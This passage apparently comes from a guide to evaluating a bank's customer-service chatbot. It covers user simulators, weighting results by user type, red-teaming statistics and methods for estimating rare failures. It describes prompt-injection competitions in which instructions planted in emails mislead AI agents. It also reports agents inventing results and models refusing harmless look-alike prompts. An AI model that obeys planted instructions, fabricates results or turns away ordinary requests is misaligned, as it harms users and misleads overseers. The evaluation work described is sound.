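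Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), the original simulator had overstated interest by 0.40 among non-buyers and 0.09 among buyers. With the new instruction, it overstated interest by 0.10 among non-buyers and understated it by 0.19 among buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction mostly moved the error from non-buyers to buyers.

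That conclusion seems too harsh, because the simulator had no information about who would eventually buy. Even a perfect imitation of the average parent would seem too keen compared with parents who later declined and too reluctant compared with those who later bought. The average error, weighted by the real share of buyers, fell from about 0.31 to 0.02, so the instruction seems to have worked well for the average customer, at least for single replies in this one setting.

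A longer instruction did badly in Zhou and colleagues' study. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages became rarer. The average outcome gap grew from 18 to 29 points. Testers can't assume that an instruction has had the intended effect, or that it has had no others.

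### Four kinds of difficult user

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) added difficult behaviour with separate software components instead of one long instruction. An ordinary simulator writes a cooperative message, and another model then changes it or adds to it. They tested five agents on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of tasks about booking restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains.

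The table gives the average relative fall in success rate across the ten combinations of agent and benchmark, calculated from the published rates. The last column covers only GPT-4.1-mini, which succeeded on 45.5% of τ-bench tasks with cooperative users.

| Behaviour | What the simulator does | Average fall in success | GPT-4.1-mini on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for unavailable services | Adds three requests that the agent has no means of meeting | 12% | 41.7% |
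| Going off topic | Chats about personal interests, and complains if the agent ignores this | 29% | 39.5% |
| Impatience | Insults, threatens or hurries the agent after a failure or delay | 11% | 45.1% |
| Incomplete messages | Writes a few words, or sends a message cut off midway | 18% | 45.4% |

Off-topic chat hurt the agents' performance more than anger did. Agents distracted by it more often failed to book anything. Requests for unavailable services led some agents to look up the same instructions repeatedly, and led one to invent results. Incomplete messages led agents to make up details when they used the MultiWOZ booking tools. All five agents apologised much more when users were angry.

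Part of the drop in performance comes from the test's rules. Shim and colleagues gave each agent 30 steps, and every apology or friendly remark used one up. An agent that would eventually have finished the task could fail because it had been polite. The researchers also dropped eight τ-bench tasks in which the right answer was to hand the customer to a human, because agents did this too readily with difficult users. A bank that is happy for its chatbot to hand over angry customers would need to score that separately.

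Combining difficult behaviours lowered the success rate further. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 92.7% of MultiWOZ tasks with cooperative users, about 88% to 91% with users who showed one difficult behaviour, and 76.1% with users who both strayed off topic and sent incomplete messages. When the researchers only described those two behaviours in the simulator's instructions, the agent succeeded on 87.6% of tasks.

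#### Keeping the goal achievable

If a simulator playing a vague user never mentions which card has failed, the chatbot can't fix the problem, and the test has measured a fault in the simulator. To prevent this, Shim and colleagues split each goal into separate facts and tracked which ones the simulator had given. When it tried to end the conversation early, the software made it supply the rest. Another model checked each finished conversation, and the researchers reran any that lacked a necessary fact.

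This makes the drops in success easier to interpret, because the agent always received what it needed, but no simulated user gives up halfway. A bank that wants to know how many customers will abandon its chatbot needs a separate test in which simulated users can leave, and real logs to decide how soon they do.

### Searching for breakdowns

Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) built *ChatChecker*, a tool that tests a chatbot using only a description of it and a connection to it. GPT-4o invents and plays characters, some ordinary and some designed to be challenging. It also marks each chatbot reply that would make the conversation hard to continue, which the researchers call a breakdown.

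They tested a tourist-information chatbot and a chatbot that helps people set goals, with five runs of ten conversations for each type of character. The table gives averages per run.

| Chatbot and characters | Conversations with a breakdown | Breakdowns | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist, ordinary | 6.8 | 22.6 | 1.6 |
| Tourist, challenging | 9.2 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| Goal-setting, ordinary | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
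| Goal-setting, challenging | 6.6 | 30.8 | 0 |

Challenging characters also talked for longer, which gave the chatbots more chances to go wrong. The goal-setting chatbot still broke down about four times as often per reply with them. The tourist chatbot's rate was no higher with challenging characters (about 0.23 breakdowns per reply) than with ordinary ones (about 0.25). GPT-4o's marking is also unreliable, since it disagreed with human judges on about a third of replies in an English test set. The crashes are better evidence because identifying them doesn't require judgment.

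Testers can also look for failures by branching from a saved conversation. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save a simulated conversation at a point where a different answer could change what happens next. They generate three alternative answers, choose the one least like the original, and continue from there, which avoids repeating the same greetings and identity checks. On the airline tasks, with two full conversations per task, failures per 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments) written by the agent rose from 15.0 without branches to 19.7 with eight. Because the method is a stress test, the share of branches that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use.

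### Is the rudeness a caricature?

A language model's idea of a difficult customer may come from fiction, and some of the examples support this. In a τ-bench task about exchanging luggage, a person playing the customer asked whether the exchange was possible and then gave a name and postcode, while GPT-4o's version of the customer wondered about being cursed with bad luck. Once Shim and colleagues' simulated customers become angry, they stay cynical until the end. The very short messages in that study imitate real ones from public chat logs, but the anger follows categories from marketing research, so it is more likely to be exaggerated.

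An exaggerated customer can still expose a real fault. If a threat crashes the chatbot, the bank has something to fix, even if customers rarely make threats. Exaggeration is a much bigger problem when estimating a failure rate. Theatrical anger may cause a chatbot to fail when it could have handled ordinary irritation. It may also be easier to recognise than a flat "no", which would make the chatbot look better than it is.

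#### Comparing whole collections of conversations

Asking people whether a simulated conversation looks real is a weak test of this objection. Nine judges preferred Shim and colleagues' simulator to the one that used only instructions about 70% of the time, but this shows only which of the two seemed better. Every conversation in a set of a thousand can also be plausible even if the conversations are far too alike or include ten times too many angry customers.

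Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained small language models on tens of thousands of real technical-support chats from the telecoms company Orange. Volunteers rated the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones, but a classifier trained to tell the two apart was right 97.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The model had written both sides of each conversation, so the classifier may have relied partly on the simulated staff's messages. When the model wrote only the customer's next message in a real chat, the classifier was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 92.9% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the message from instructions.

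A classifier's score doesn't show what is wrong with a simulator. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared collections of conversations on eight features: length, purpose, feedback, emotion, personal details, knowledge, language and errors. They took about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, summarised what each user wanted, and had seven simulators pursue the same goals with the same chatbot. For categorical features, they measured the share of one collection that would have to change category to match the other.

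By that measure, 45.4% of GPT-4o-mini's feedback to the chatbot was in the wrong category, largely because it gave far more praise than real users do. It also wrote 418 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users, and made fewer mistakes. Giving simulators a detailed character may make them less realistic, since it made them wordier and even more inclined to talk about themselves. GPT-5.2 with a detailed character wrote 2,102 words per conversation.

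The real conversations in this comparison were also selected. Liu and colleagues used the non-toxic part of WildChat and kept only users who spent at least four turns on one task. A simulator could match these conversations perfectly and still leave out hostile users and those who gave up after one reply. The bank should make the same comparison with its own conversations, including the abandoned ones.

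#### Learning from logs instead of instructions

Putting real examples in a simulator's instructions may not be enough to make it write like a real user. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, reports that the simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier could still easily tell the two apart after the researchers added short real messages to the simulator's instructions.

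Training a simulator on logs has worked better in some tests. *TRACER* (2026) trained one for customer service, and judges marked only 3% of its samples as lacking human imperfections such as typos and unfinished sentences, compared with at least 93.8% for the Gemini and Doubao models. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, only 6.7% of the feedback from UserLM, a simulator trained on WildChat, was in the wrong category. UserLM had an advantage, because many of the real conversations also came from WildChat.

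Suh and colleagues tested whether such realism matters to people. They trained copies of an assistant with different user simulators and asked 283 participants which copy they preferred. The copy trained with a simulator that followed instructions won 51% of comparisons against the original assistant, which was not a detectable difference. The copy trained with a simulator built from WildChat won 58%.

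Log-trained simulators learn how people write to chatbots but can struggle to keep to a complicated assigned goal. On τ-bench, UserLM sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent instead of playing the user, and its index was only 62.0. The bank may do best with an instruction-following model to manage the goal and a log-trained model to word the messages, though it would have to test that combination.

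### Simulated patients and real people

A simulator can write convincingly and still mispredict how people will fare. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Each person had to decide what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name possible conditions. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

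The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. Finally, they replaced the participants with simulated patients in 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

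People without a model did no worse at choosing care than people with one, and they did better at naming conditions. The simulated patients therefore made the models look useful even though the models didn't help these participants.

The simulated results didn't even predict which problems people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical problem, the simulated patients chose the right care in all ten attempts or in none. When their score was ten points higher, people's score was only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the two scores were unrelated.

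Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete account of the symptoms, and in nine of those the person never added more. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. Most simulators are built to reproduce only the incomplete accounts, if even those. A language model playing the patient probably also recognises a correct diagnosis when it reads one, even if its instructions say that it has no medical knowledge.

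The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants had no symptoms of their own, and the researchers tried only one set of instructions for the simulated patients. The results don't rule out simulation, but they do show that a tester should check what people do with an answer as well as what the chatbot says. For the bank, that means checking whether customers can follow the steps for unblocking a card.

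### A procedure for the bank

1. Read about 300 random conversations and count the difficult behaviours. Before launch, the bank can use chats between customers and its staff, although people may write differently to a machine.
2. Take the goals from real conversations, and use the same goals for every type of simulated user.
3. Change one behaviour at a time, as RealSWE did when it removed information from coding requests, then test the combinations that often occur together.
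4. Check that the simulator stated every necessary fact and kept to its goal. In Nakash and colleagues' airline tests, a judge found that 28% of the ordinary simulator's messages missed the intent of the task. Count such conversations separately from the chatbot's failures.
5. Weight each result by how common that type of user is.
6. Have people attempt some of the same goals.

The fifth step answers the objection that the frequency of difficult users is arbitrary. Suppose the bank finds the following, in invented figures:

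| Type of user | Share of real conversations | Failure rate in simulation | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 55% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Vague | 25% | 22% | 5.5% |
| Impatient | 10% | 14% | 1.4% |
| Vague and impatient | 10% | 35% | 3.5% |
| All | 100% | | 15.9% |

A tester who simulated equal numbers of each type and took the plain average would report about 20%. The shares are also uncertain. The bank found 30 vague and impatient customers among 300, so it can be fairly confident that their true share is between 7% and 14%. If the share of cooperative users rises or falls to compensate, the overall failure rate would be between about 15.2% and 16.9%, and the bank should report that range.

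The bank may not need the shares to choose between two chatbots. If the second chatbot fails less often in all four rows, it fails less often overall, whatever the shares are.

The weights can't correct for exaggerated simulated users, because the failure rates in the table still come from invented messages. To check for exaggeration, the bank can replace the invented messages in simulated conversations with impatient ones from its logs. If the failure rate for impatient users rises from 14% to 25%, the simulated impatience was too easy to handle. If the rate drops to 10%, the impatience was exaggerated. A person should choose the real messages, because they have to fit the conversation.

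For the last step, Zhou and colleagues recommend a small set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. They also advise keeping the human conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to check it. A small sample allows only a rough check. If the chatbot succeeds in 80 of 100 human conversations, the 95% interval is about 71% to 87%, which would rule out a simulator's predicted success rate of 95% but not one of 84%. The bank should also check whether people and simulators favour the same chatbot. Recruited people will probably be more patient than customers, so a limited launch to a random 1% of customers, with staff ready to take over, would be a better final check.

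## Testing hostile inputs and failures too rare to sample

Vague and impatient customers appear in every week's logs, so the bank can count them and weight its results to match. This works much less well for people trying to break the chatbot, and for failures that happen once in a million replies. Evaluators usually simulate attackers in a stress test, which shows whether someone can make the chatbot fail. It doesn't give a failure rate, because that also depends on how often people send inputs like those in the test.

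Suppose a security firm writes 200 attacks on the bank's chatbot and 60 of them succeed. With the same 30% success rate, the bank should expect 3,000 successful attacks per million messages if one message in 100 is an attack like these, 30 if one in 10,000 is, and fewer than one if one in a million is.

The 30% also depends on how the firm picked its attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition to mislead AI agents by planting instructions in material the agents read, such as emails. Attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time. The organisers then selected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and ran them all on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 45% succeeded. OpenAI's difficult prompts likewise exaggerated failure rates because they came from earlier models' failures.

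The success rate also depends on what counts as one attack. Participants in the competition could try an attack, look at the reply and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, yet participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If a fraudster tries 20 independent attacks on the bank's chatbot, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%.

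### Why last month's attacks are a poor guide

Attackers adapt to the system they are attacking, using each reply to write their next message. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) models attacks mathematically as depending on both the application and its defences. When the bank adds a filter, it therefore changes which attacks people send as well as how many get through, but its old log contains only attacks written against the old chatbot.

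Attackers also copy attacks that work. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successes. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For some models, the number of successes rose sharply when participants found a template that worked widely, although each model's success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition. The researchers removed exact duplicates, so we can't tell from their data how far a published attack would spread. For the bank, the number of failures may depend mostly on whether anyone posts a working attack online.

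A single post brought Tay a flood of abuse. Suppose the bank has 30 successful attacks a month for eleven months, then someone shares a working attack and the twelfth month has 6,030. The average is 530 a month, which is far from the actual count in every month. A random sample from any of the quiet months would have given a narrow confidence interval and no warning of the surge.

### Reporting a range of attack shares

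Since the bank can't forecast well what share of messages will be attacks, it should report results for several assumed shares and work out the share at which its decision would change. Suppose it expects a million messages a month and would delay the launch if it expected more than 50 of them to be successful attacks.

| Assumed share of attacks | Attacks per month | Expected successes | Decision |
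|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | Launch |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 30 | Launch |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | Delay |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 3,000 | Delay |

The decision changes at:

50 / (1,000,000 × 0.30) = 1 message in 6,000

The bank now only has to judge whether attacks are likely to exceed one message in 6,000, which is easier than estimating their exact share. If it estimates from an older chatbot's logs that attacks make up one message in 50,000, they would have to become more than eight times as common to change the decision. A burst of attacks could raise the share that much in an afternoon, so a quick way to switch off the chatbot might be more useful to the bank than a better estimate.

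Testing more attacks wouldn't help much. With 60 successes out of 200, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 24% to 37%, which puts the switching point between one message in 4,800 and one in 7,300. It is more uncertain whether real attackers are as skilled as the security firm. If only 3% of real attacks work, the switching point is one in 600. The bank should therefore vary the success rate in its table as well as the share of attacks.

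### Who writes the attacks

In 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on its early language models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues report in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) that 324 US crowdworkers wrote the attacks, and that about 50 of them wrote roughly 80%. None of the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey was aged 18 to 24, the age group for which Microsoft had built Tay. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population.

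The instructions and the pay shaped what these people wrote. Ganguli and colleagues asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep each attack to one topic, which probably removed much of the crude abuse that the public sends. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, however good their attacks were. Some saved time by reusing one sentence with a few words changed. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's staff found kinds of attack that worked but are missing from the dataset.

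The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. But they saw two replies at every turn and could continue with the worse one, which gave them twice as many chances as a real user would have. Reviewers who read a sample of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. *STAR* (2024) later collected 1,614 hours of paid attacks, again only from US residents. Both datasets probably contain few attacks that depend on another country's language or politics.

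#### Prizes and rules

Public competitions attract more skilled attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in a month, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Those criteria reward quick successes and reuse of methods that already work, whereas a thief who wants to get into one rich customer's account might spend weeks on it and need to succeed only once.

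Dziemian and colleagues' competition had 464 participants, a $40,000 prize pool and a three-week limit. Some of its conditions made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked some companies to turn off the extra filters that protect their models. Attacks were also harder in one way, because each participant could plant only one piece of text and couldn't follow up after the agent replied. The researchers describe the success rates as an upper limit on vulnerability to single-step attacks, not as the frequency of attacks in the real world. That limit applies only to attackers about as capable as the participants.

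The competition is better evidence about which models are harder to attack. The organisers hid the models' names and randomised which one each participant saw first. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relationship with the attack success rate. Participants could still choose where to spend their time, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

The organisers have kept repeating the competition with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Reflection, describes a separate three-week contest that offers prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. These targets are more realistic, but the attackers still want a prize and have agreed to the contest's rules. An evaluator who uses attacks from any of these sources should record the rules, the payment criteria, the time limit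 and how many attacks each person contributed.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Even without an attacker, some failures are so rare that evaluators would need hundreds of thousands of tests under the rule of three. Several methods need far fewer tests, but all require the evaluator to specify the inputs first.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws more often from the cases likely to fail, then corrects for having done so. The sampling weights that the bank used for its strata are a simple version. Let p(x) be the chance of case x in normal use and q(x) its chance in the test. If y_i is 1 when case i is a failure and 0 when it isn't, then with n tests:

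estimated failure rate = (1 / n) × Σ y_i × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

The rare case being sampled can be a message or a reply. Suppose the bank wants to know how often its chatbot answers one particular message with a certain harmful reply. It alters a copy of the model to make that reply much more likely, and the copy gives it in 100 of 1,000 tries. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it could write, so software can compute the reply's probability under both versions. If that is 1 in 100,000 for the original and 1 in 10 for the copy, each failure gets a weight of 0.0001, which is the first probability divided by the second. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Testing the original 1,000 times would almost certainly not have produced the reply at all.

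Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, create the altered copy by comparing a model before and after safety training and exaggerating the difference in reverse. In one coding example, the original model usually produced no failures in 2,000 attempts, while the altered copy failed in 124 of 1,024. Their method estimates the original model's failure rate by weighting these failures and extending the trend in the rate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method worked for failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 labelled replies.

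The altered version must be able to fail in every way the original can, because no weight can correct for a harmful reply whose q(x) is zero. Reichherzer and colleagues found weighting more accurate than the trend for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer code with several kinds of failure, the altered model didn't always reproduce them all, and the weighted estimates were sometimes far off.

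When the cases are inputs, the savings depend on how concentrated the failures are. Failures could be very concentrated in the easy maths problems that Kim and colleagues used. On one problem, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

#### Forecasting from the worst inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test to forecast the worst case among many more messages. A model can answer the same message safely 999 times and harmfully once. The researchers call the chance of a harmful reply the message's elicitation probability, p. Measuring p for each message gives much more information than recording whether a single reply was harmful.

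The method converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, suggests that the top score often rises by about the same amount each time the number of messages grows tenfold. That is the same as −ln p shrinking by a constant factor. In this invented example, the factor is 0.75:

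| Number of messages | −ln p for the worst message | Chance that it gets a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested this with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 questions about each. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

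A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast may still be accurate enough for the bank to judge whether a problem is likely to appear after launch. The forecast can also be sensitive to which messages are in the test, because it uses only ten of them. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, or of a key word within it, because that takes little compute, but a model can usually word the same harmful answer in many ways.

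Besides the worst message, many low-risk messages can add up to a large risk. If the bank receives 100,000 messages and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, with larger errors than for some of their other measures.

#### Weighted-ensemble sampling

A harmful reply often shows signs of trouble before it is complete. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use those signs to decide which half-written replies deserve more attention. Their method works as follows:

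1. The model starts many replies to the same message, all with equal weight.
2. At set points, software sorts the unfinished replies into groups by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. It copies replies in the promising groups and drops some from the others, while keeping each group's total weight the same.
4. The model continues from the replies that remain, and the process repeats.
5. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the replies that failed.

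Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished replies with a weight of 0.001 each, and ten of them look risky. The software expands the risky group to 500 replies and cuts the other 990 to 500. Each risky reply now has a weight of 0.01 / 500, or 0.00002. If 50 risky replies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. The 500 risky replies grew from only ten beginnings, so they carry less information than 500 separate ones.

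The estimate is unbiased no matter how the software sorts the replies, but poor sorting makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues tried the method on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. Sorting by the model's internal activity early on and by a toxicity score later was up to 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Sorting by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and random sorting was even less efficient.

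The most accurate version was 1.0% away from the reference rate on average, but this close match is partly luck because both figures are rough. The average covers 40 runs of 14,336 replies each, and the typical variation between runs was larger than the rate itself. The reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million.

The researchers also tested requests for harmful material on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model. With 1,024 replies per run, the average estimates differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26%, less than those of two rival methods. But these failures weren't very rare, occurring in 0.25% to 3.8% of replies. For the two more common kinds of failure, the estimates varied between runs at least as much as they would have with plain sampling.

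A clearer advantage is that the bank could change its definition of failure later and reuse the same replies. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text in stages, estimates from the better versions of their method stayed within about 3% of the reference rates. Two methods that had focused on the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low under the widest one.

#### Which kind of mistake matters more

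Some methods for estimating the probability of rare events tend to guess too low, and others too high. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several methods on very small language models, using events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Another, which tended to overestimate, did best when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, but the researchers' own method often did better when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally.

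A bank checking whether its chatbot reveals card numbers would probably prefer to overestimate the failure rate, which creates some unnecessary work. It should decide this before it sees the estimates, or it may be tempted to pick the method with the most convenient answer.

### A precise answer about the wrong inputs

None of these methods measures what people actually send. Jones and colleagues assume that test messages and real messages come from the same distribution, though they note that attackers may adapt. Liu and colleagues start from one fixed message. Kim and colleagues gave every version of a maths problem the same probability, without measuring which problems people actually ask. When the messages come from cooperative testers, the methods give precise estimates that apply only to cooperative testers.

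Suppose the chatbot reveals too much in 2% of its replies to people asking about a dead relative's account, and never in other replies. These requests make up 1 in 10,000 of the messages the bank's employees wrote, but 1 in 200 of the messages customers send. The bank tests 10,000 such requests and finds 200 failures. Using the employees' share for p(x), it calculates a failure rate of 2 per million messages, with a standard error of only 0.14 per million. The true rate among customers is 100 per million.

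If the bank learns what share of customers' messages are of a given kind, it can correct its estimate without another test, but only if the employees wrote some messages of that kind. A forecast from 1,000 of the employees' messages describes the worst of 100,000 messages that similar employees would write, which wouldn't include a man's request for his former wife's address.

The bank can instead combine the two kinds of sampling. It could draw a few hundred messages from real traffic, oversampling hostile ones, and use a rare-event method to estimate the chance of a harmful reply to each. Applying the sampling weights to those chances would give the rate of harmful replies for that period's traffic. This is slow and takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense only for failures serious enough to matter at one in a million. It also doesn't predict how many attackers will come next month.

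### The cost of refusing too much

Adding more hostile inputs to an evaluation set can favor chatbots that refuse too much. A chatbot that refuses every message passes every test made only of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues saw a milder version of this in 2022, when the models that were hardest to attack tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers. If the bank chooses its chatbot only by how often attacks succeed, it may buy one that turns away ordinary customers.

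To prevent this, each set of hostile inputs needs a set of harmless look-alikes. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests. The look-alike for the man who wants his former wife's address might be a recently divorced customer asking which address the bank has for her own account.

How often models refuse harmless look-alikes depends heavily on the wording. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes pairs in which the harmless prompt shares important words with the harmful one. Models almost never refused harmless prompts that openly stated a protective purpose, such as explaining how to prevent a crime, but they refused about 18% to 20% of those with more ambiguous wording. Look-alikes are therefore a stress test too, and a chatbot's refusal rate on them doesn't show how many ordinary customers it will refuse. The bank needs a random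 sample of ordinary messages to measure that.

Refusals and harmful replies also need separate counts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports XSTest results for a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. It refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones, and gave harmful replies to 27.3% of the unsafe prompts. At least 16% of the replies to unsafe prompts were therefore neither refusals nor harmful, so counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have overstated the rate of harmful replies.

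The measured rate of wrongful refusals is more reliable than that of harmful replies. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two graders agreed almost perfectly about wrongful refusals (correlation 0.990) but much less about harmful replies (0.356). Results also varied between benchmarks, so a model that seemed well balanced on one could refuse far too much on another.

#### Choosing between a strict chatbot and a permissive one

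Pfister and colleagues combine security and usefulness in one formula:

value = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

They suggest measuring security as the share of attackers who never succeed, and usefulness as the share of ordinary users who complete a session without the system blocking anything. The developer weights the two measures by choosing λ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula makes that choice visible but doesn't determine what λ should be.

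The bank may find it easier to compare costs directly. Suppose it has these invented results for two chatbots:

| | Permissive chatbot | Strict chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 30% | 5% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 8% | 40% |
| Ordinary messages refused | 0.5% | 3% |

If one message in 10,000 is an attack, then over a million messages the strict chatbot prevents 25 successful attacks and wrongly refuses about 25,000 more ordinary messages. At that rate, it is the better choice only if a successful attack does more harm than about 1,000 wrongful refusals. If the bank thinks a successful attack does as much harm as 100 wrongful refusals, it should choose the strict chatbot only if more than about one message in 1,000 is an attack. A test using only attacks would favour the strict chatbot in every case.

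Counting refusals can miss other harm to ordinary users. Pfister and colleagues found that some defences make answers worse without blocking anything, and suggest checking whether replies to these users get shorter. The bank should also have people read a sample of the strict chatbot's answers to ordinary customers, because a vague reply about a blocked card may be no more useful than a refusal.
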